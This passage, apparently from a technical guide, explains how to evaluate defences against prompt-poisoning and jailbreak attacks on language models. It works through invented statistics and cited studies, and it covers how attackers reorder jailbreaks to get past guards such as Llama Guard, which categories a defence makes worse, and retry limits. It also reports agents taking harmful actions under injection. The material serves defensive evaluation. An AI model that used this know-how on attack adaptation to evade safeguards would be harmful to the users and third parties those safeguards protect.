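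### A worked example

In an invented example, a guard deletes suspicious passages before a target model answers. The evaluator tests it on 2,000 distinct queries, 400 in each of five attack categories. The retrieved passages are the same in every run. An attack succeeds only if the answer fully adopts the false claim, and the evaluator has set a tolerance of 3 points.

| Attack category | No defence | Repeat, no defence | With guard | G | L | Change in points (95% interval) | McNemar p |
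|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations | 160 | 158 | 110 | 10 | 60 | −12.5 (−16.4 to −8.6) | below 0.0001 |
| Fake authority | 180 | 182 | 144 | 14 | 50 | −9.0 (−12.8 to −5.2) | below 0.0001 |
| Fabricated reviews | 140 | 139 | 136 | 22 | 26 | −1.0 (−4.4 to +2.4) | 0.67 |
| Structured formatting | 150 | 151 | 166 | 32 | 16 | +4.0 (+0.6 to +7.4) | 0.03 |
| Reasoning chains | 120 | 118 | 154 | 52 | 18 | +8.5 (+4.5 to +12.5) | 0.00006 |
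| All | 750 | 748 | 710 | 130 | 170 | −2.0 (−3.7 to −0.3) | 0.02 |

Overall attack success fell from 37.5% to 35.5% with the guard. In the repeat baseline run, 90 attacks changed from failure to success and 92 from success to failure, so there is no sign that the system drifted. On 400 harmless queries, the number of correct answers fell only from 352 to 346, so the guard isn't broken.

Attack success rose in two categories. With Holm's correction, the thresholds for the five p-values, from smallest to largest, are 0.010, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Fake citations, fake authority and reasoning chains have p-values below their thresholds. Structured formatting has the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.029, which is just above its threshold of 0.025.

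The log shows where the changes happened.

| Attack category | Items where the guard deleted something | G and L on those items | G and L on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations | 240 | 4 and 53 | 6 and 7 |
| Fake authority | 210 | 7 and 42 | 7 and 8 |
| Fabricated reviews | 60 | 6 and 9 | 16 and 17 |
| Structured formatting | 30 | 2 and 3 | 30 and 13 |
| Reasoning chains | 150 | 44 and 8 | 8 and 10 |

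For structured formatting, the whole rise in attack success came from the 370 items where the guard deleted nothing. On the other 30, the number of successful attacks fell by one. Deletion therefore did not cause the rise, and the category would not count as amplified even if the rise had been statistically significant. A split of 30 to 13 is uneven enough that the evaluator should check whether the two runs used the same settings and then rerun those items.

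Reasoning chains show the opposite pattern. On the 150 items that the guard touched, successes rose from 45 to 81, while on the other 250 they fell from 75 to 73. Those 150 items are not unusually unstable, with 7 new successes and 6 new failures in the repeat baseline run, so the guard amplified attacks in this category.

The Gail-Simon test confirms that the effects go in opposite directions. Q(rise) is 5.4 + 17.2 = 22.6 and Q(fall) is 60.9, so Q, the smaller of the two, is 22.6 and p is about 0.00003. Deletion didn't cause the rise in structured formatting. If the evaluator therefore counts that category as no change, Q drops to 17.2 and p is still only about 0.0003.

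Partial pooling reduces the estimate for reasoning chains only slightly, from 8.5 to 7.9 points, because the categories differ far more than their standard errors would explain. With 40 items per category and the same variation between true effects, it would have reduced the estimate to about 4.7 points.

For fabricated reviews, the upper end of the interval is 2.4 points, which is below the tolerance, so the evaluator can say that any rise is too small to matter. That is a stronger statement than "not significant", and with only 100 items the interval would have been too wide to support it.

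The test shows that the guard's deletions raised attack success for reasoning chains, but not which deletions did so. The evaluator can identify them by restoring the deleted passages one at a time in the 44 queries where the attack succeeded only with the guard on.

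## What category results mean for deploying a defence

Once an evaluator has confirmed that a defence raises attack success in one category, the operator has to decide whether the reductions in other categories make up for it. The average alone isn't enough to decide this, because it is based on a fixed mix of attacks, and attackers choose what they send.

### Attackers who choose their attack

Take an invented defence tested on three equally common attack categories.

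| Attack category | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 60% | 10% |
| Fake citations | 40% | 10% |
| Reasoning chains | 50% | 65% |
| Average | 50% | 28% |
| Most successful category | 60% | 65% |

An attacker who picks a category at random does much worse against the defence, but one who knows which category works best does slightly better than without it, by switching from role-play to reasoning chains. Security researchers model this kind of choice as a Stackelberg game. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) explains that the attacker in such a game observes the defender's strategy and then picks a target. If every attacker behaves like this, only the bottom row of the table matters.

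Real attackers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a share s of them know the best attack against whichever system they face, and the rest choose at random. The success rate is then 0.50 + 0.10s without the defence and 0.283 + 0.367s with it. The defence raises the overall success rate only if s is above about 81%.

Whether the defence helps also depends on how many times an attacker tries. If attempts are independent, the defence lowers the chance of at least one success from 88% to 72% for an attacker who tries each category once. For an attacker who makes three attempts with the best attack, it raises that chance from 94% to 96%.

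A confirmed rise in one category doesn't always help an attacker who can choose the category with the highest success rate. In the worked example of a guard that deletes passages, success with reasoning chains rose from 30% to 38.5%, but the highest rate in any category fell from 45% (fake authority) to 41.5% (structured formatting).

Benchmarks with many attacks can hide a large rise in the success of one of them. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with eleven attacks. They estimate that one attack made up about an eleventh of the attacked prompts for one model. At that share, a defence that raised the attack's success rate by 30 percentage points and left the others unchanged would raise the average by less than 3 points. The paper's results by attack category are more useful to an operator. Role-play attacks, template attacks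 and attacks that wrap the request in a fixed format had some of the highest success rates.

### An attacker who reorders known attacks

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) measured how much an attacker can recover by adapting to a defence. It used a fixed library of 30 jailbreaks against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For each harmful request, the attacker tried up to five different jailbreaks and stopped at the first success. The simplest strategy kept the jailbreaks in a fixed order, based on how often each had succeeded on an earlier set of requests. Other strategies had a language model rank the jailbreaks for each request, updated the order using results from previous requests, or did both.

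The study repeated the test with three defences. One of them, Backtranslation, infers the user's actual request from the model's answer. The table gives the share of requests for which the attacker succeeded within five tries.

| How the attacker orders the attacks | No defence | Backtranslation | SmoothLLM | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rates only | 77.0% | 62.0% | 51.0% | 19.0% |
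| Past rates and feedback | 77.6% | 62.2% | 54.8% | 25.4% |
| Past rates and model ranking | 79.0% | 67.0% | 54.0% | 28.0% |
| All three | 79.8% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 34.6% |

With the old order, Llama Guard seemed to cut attack success by 58 points, but it cut success by 45 points against the attacker who used both the model's ranking and feedback. The guard had changed which attacks worked best. The attack with the best past record dropped out of the top ten, and the previously seventh-ranked attack became the most successful.

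All four strategies succeeded much less often with Llama Guard than without it, so this is not amplification. However, the ranking changed, and the benefit is smaller than the fixed order suggests. Even 34.6% may understate the risk, since an attacker could make more than five tries or write new attacks that the library doesn't contain.

### Weighting successes by severity

Attack success rates treat all successes as equally bad. To change that, an operator can give each category a harm weight h(c), the harm that one success does, and compare

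expected harm per attempt = sum over all categories of w(c) × h(c) × success rate,

where w(c) is again the category's share of attempts. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, offer one set of weights. They measured how many unnecessary tool calls a defence would let an agent make, and weighted each call by whether its effect is reversible and how far it reaches:

- 1 for a reversible action that affects only the user
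- 3 for a reversible action that affects a third party
- 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user
- 27 for an irreversible action that affects a third party or moves money.

In the invented example, suppose that role-play and fake citations have a weight of 1 and the weight for reasoning chains varies.

| Weight for reasoning chains | Harm per 100 attempts, no defence | Harm per 100 attempts, with defence |
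|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 28 |
| 3 | 83 | 72 |
| 9 | 183 | 202 |
| 27 | 483 | 592 |

Deploying the defence reduces expected harm unless a successful attack with reasoning chains is more than about 5.3 times as bad as one in the other two categories. Beyond that threshold, deploying it increases expected harm.

Attack categories describe techniques, and an attacker can use the same technique for mild or severe purposes. Giving reasoning-chain attacks a high weight makes sense only if they tend to have worse consequences when they succeed. It is usually safer to weight each outcome by its consequences.

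The exact weights are a matter of judgement, but they may not matter much when comparing defences. Sharma and colleagues tried six weightings, and the ranking of defences stayed mostly the same, with rank correlations of at least 0.67. Counting every call equally changed the ranking most.

Measuring severity can also reveal a problem that the success rate hides. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) graded the worst action an agent took in each run on a seven-level scale. One test used spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. On GPT-4o mini, spotlighting lowered attack success from 48% to 40%, but runs at the two worst levels rose from 1 in 50 to 3 in 50. At those levels, the agent gave someone else access or carried out a chain of increasingly harmful actions.

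Chance could easily explain two extra runs with the worst outcomes (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.6). Over the same runs, cases at the next level down, where the effect reached another person or shared data, fell from 30 to 24. Even if both changes are real, spotlighting increased total harm only if the worst outcomes are more than three times as bad as the next-level cases. The other three models in the study took no harmful actions with or without the defence.

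### Changing the defence

An operator who finds a real rise may do better to change the part of the defence that caused it than to keep the defence as it is or remove it.

| Cause of the rise | Possible change |
|---|---|
| The guard deletes honest passages | Block the exchange, or label passages instead of removing them |
| The system or the attacker keeps trying | Limit retries |
| The defence makes one kind of attack work better | Switch it off for that category |
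| The guard misses one kind of attack while removing evidence against it | Add a specialised detector |

Blocking the whole exchange when the guard flags a passage restores the guarantee that a blocking-only guard cannot raise attack success, but it also increases refusals. C-GEO Guard flagged 2.3% of clean passages in *Counter-GEO-Bench*, where each query came with about 11 passages. If those flags were independent, refusing after any flag would block about 23% of clean queries. Flags probably cluster on certain queries, so the real share would be lower. Blocking also lets an attacker easily suppress an answer by publishing one page that the guard flags.

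A very sensitive filter can have the same effect as blocking nearly everything. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) tests filters for poisoned passages and counts a filter as blocking rather than detecting if it catches every poisoned passage but also flags more than half of the clean ones. None of the studies discussed here compared blocking with deletion using the same guard.

A defence can also do something between deleting one passage and refusing to answer. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence of the same name that compares claims across documents. It then either gives the model a consistent set of claims that several sources support, or sets the documents aside and has the model answer from its training. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues tested it on four sets of questions with long answers, and report that it made answers more factual when some or all of the evidence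 was false. An attacker may get past the first option by publishing the same claim on several sites, and the second loses whatever the model didn't learn in training, such as recent news.

Labelling keeps the genuine passages but also leaves the false ones in the target model's input. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a test in which credibility labels cut one poisoning attack's success from 89.2% to 45.7%. Many attacks still worked because a model can rely on a passage despite its label. A related method, CrAM, reduces a model's attention to passages with low credibility scores, according to *ReliabilityRAG* (2025). This requires access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a model through an API usually doesn't have.

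If a system regenerates answers that its filter rejects, a bad filter can amplify attacks through repeated retries. Refusing after the first rejection instead of retrying removes this amplification, but ordinary users get more refusals. Nobody appears to have tested this with a real guard.

Better evidence supports limiting the attacker's tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, K independent tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance grows to about 60% over 90 tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama-2-7B the same 50 plain harmful requests 100 times each. With one answer per request, their language-model judge found no successes, but with 100 it found at least one for half the requests. Some of that increase may come from judging errors, since more answers give the judge more chances to make a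 mistake.

Against GPT-5.2 with Llama Guard, the most adaptive attacker in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* succeeded on 14.0% of requests with one try, 33.2% within three and 34.6% within five. Lowering a limit on tries from five to three would barely help, while a limit of one would more than halve attack success. But a strict limit stops users from rewording a harmless request that the guard blocked by mistake. It also works only if the service can tell that the tries come from the same person, or makes each try take substantial time, effort or money. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) derives this limitation for attackers with several accounts.

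In the invented example, switching the defence off for reasoning chains would return their attack success rate to 50% and keep the other two categories at 10%, for an average of 23%. But the system would have to identify the category before determining whether the request was an attack, and if it could reliably identify these attacks, it could block them instead. An attacker could also disguise a role-play prompt as a reasoning chain to turn the defence off, and role-play attacks would again succeed 60% of the time.

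Switching a guard off for one attack category is more practical when the category depends on something the system can easily check, such as whether the input contains an image. We found no published test of this approach. The closest tested method steers an image generator away from only the most relevant kind of harm. When GPT-4o chose that category in advance, misclassified prompts weakened the protection.

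A specialised detector has the strongest test results of these changes. C-GEO Guard nearly halved average attack success, and its developers trained it on only 293 false documents and a larger set of honest ones. Someone still has to collect such examples for each new kind of attack. On pages that a different model had rewritten, accuracy on the honest versions fell from 86.8% to 82.6%, so the harm to ordinary users may be greater outside the main benchmark.

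The developers did not test attackers who know about the detector and write text to evade it. C-GEO Guard also deletes passages, so it could still help an attacker in any category it misses. An operator who adds a detector therefore needs to retest the combined system. Adding a preprocessor, for example, weakened Llama Guard against code-completion attacks.

### The case for keeping the defence

Removing a defence brings back every attack it was stopping. If an operator removed Llama Guard from GPT-5.2 because some attacks had moved up the ranking, the most adaptive attacker's success rate would rise from 34.6% back to 79.8%. Removing Granite Guardian from the search system in *Counter-GEO-Bench* would raise attack success by only 1.7 points on average. An operator has less reason to accept a possible rise in some categories when the defence achieves so little overall.

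Uncertainty can be part of the same calculation as severity. Suppose reasoning chains in the invented example have a harm weight of 9, and the evaluator isn't sure that the 15-point rise is real. If it is, the defence increases expected harm. If the true change is zero, the defence reduces harm, because success in the other two categories still falls by 50 and 30 points. With equal numbers of attempts in each category, removing the defence reduces expected harm only if the probability that the rise is real is above

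(50 + 30) / (9 × 15) = 59%.

If there is a 50% chance that the rise is real, the operator should keep the defence and run a larger test of that category. At a weight of 27, the threshold for switching the defence off drops to about 20%, so waiting for firm proof could do more harm than switching it off.
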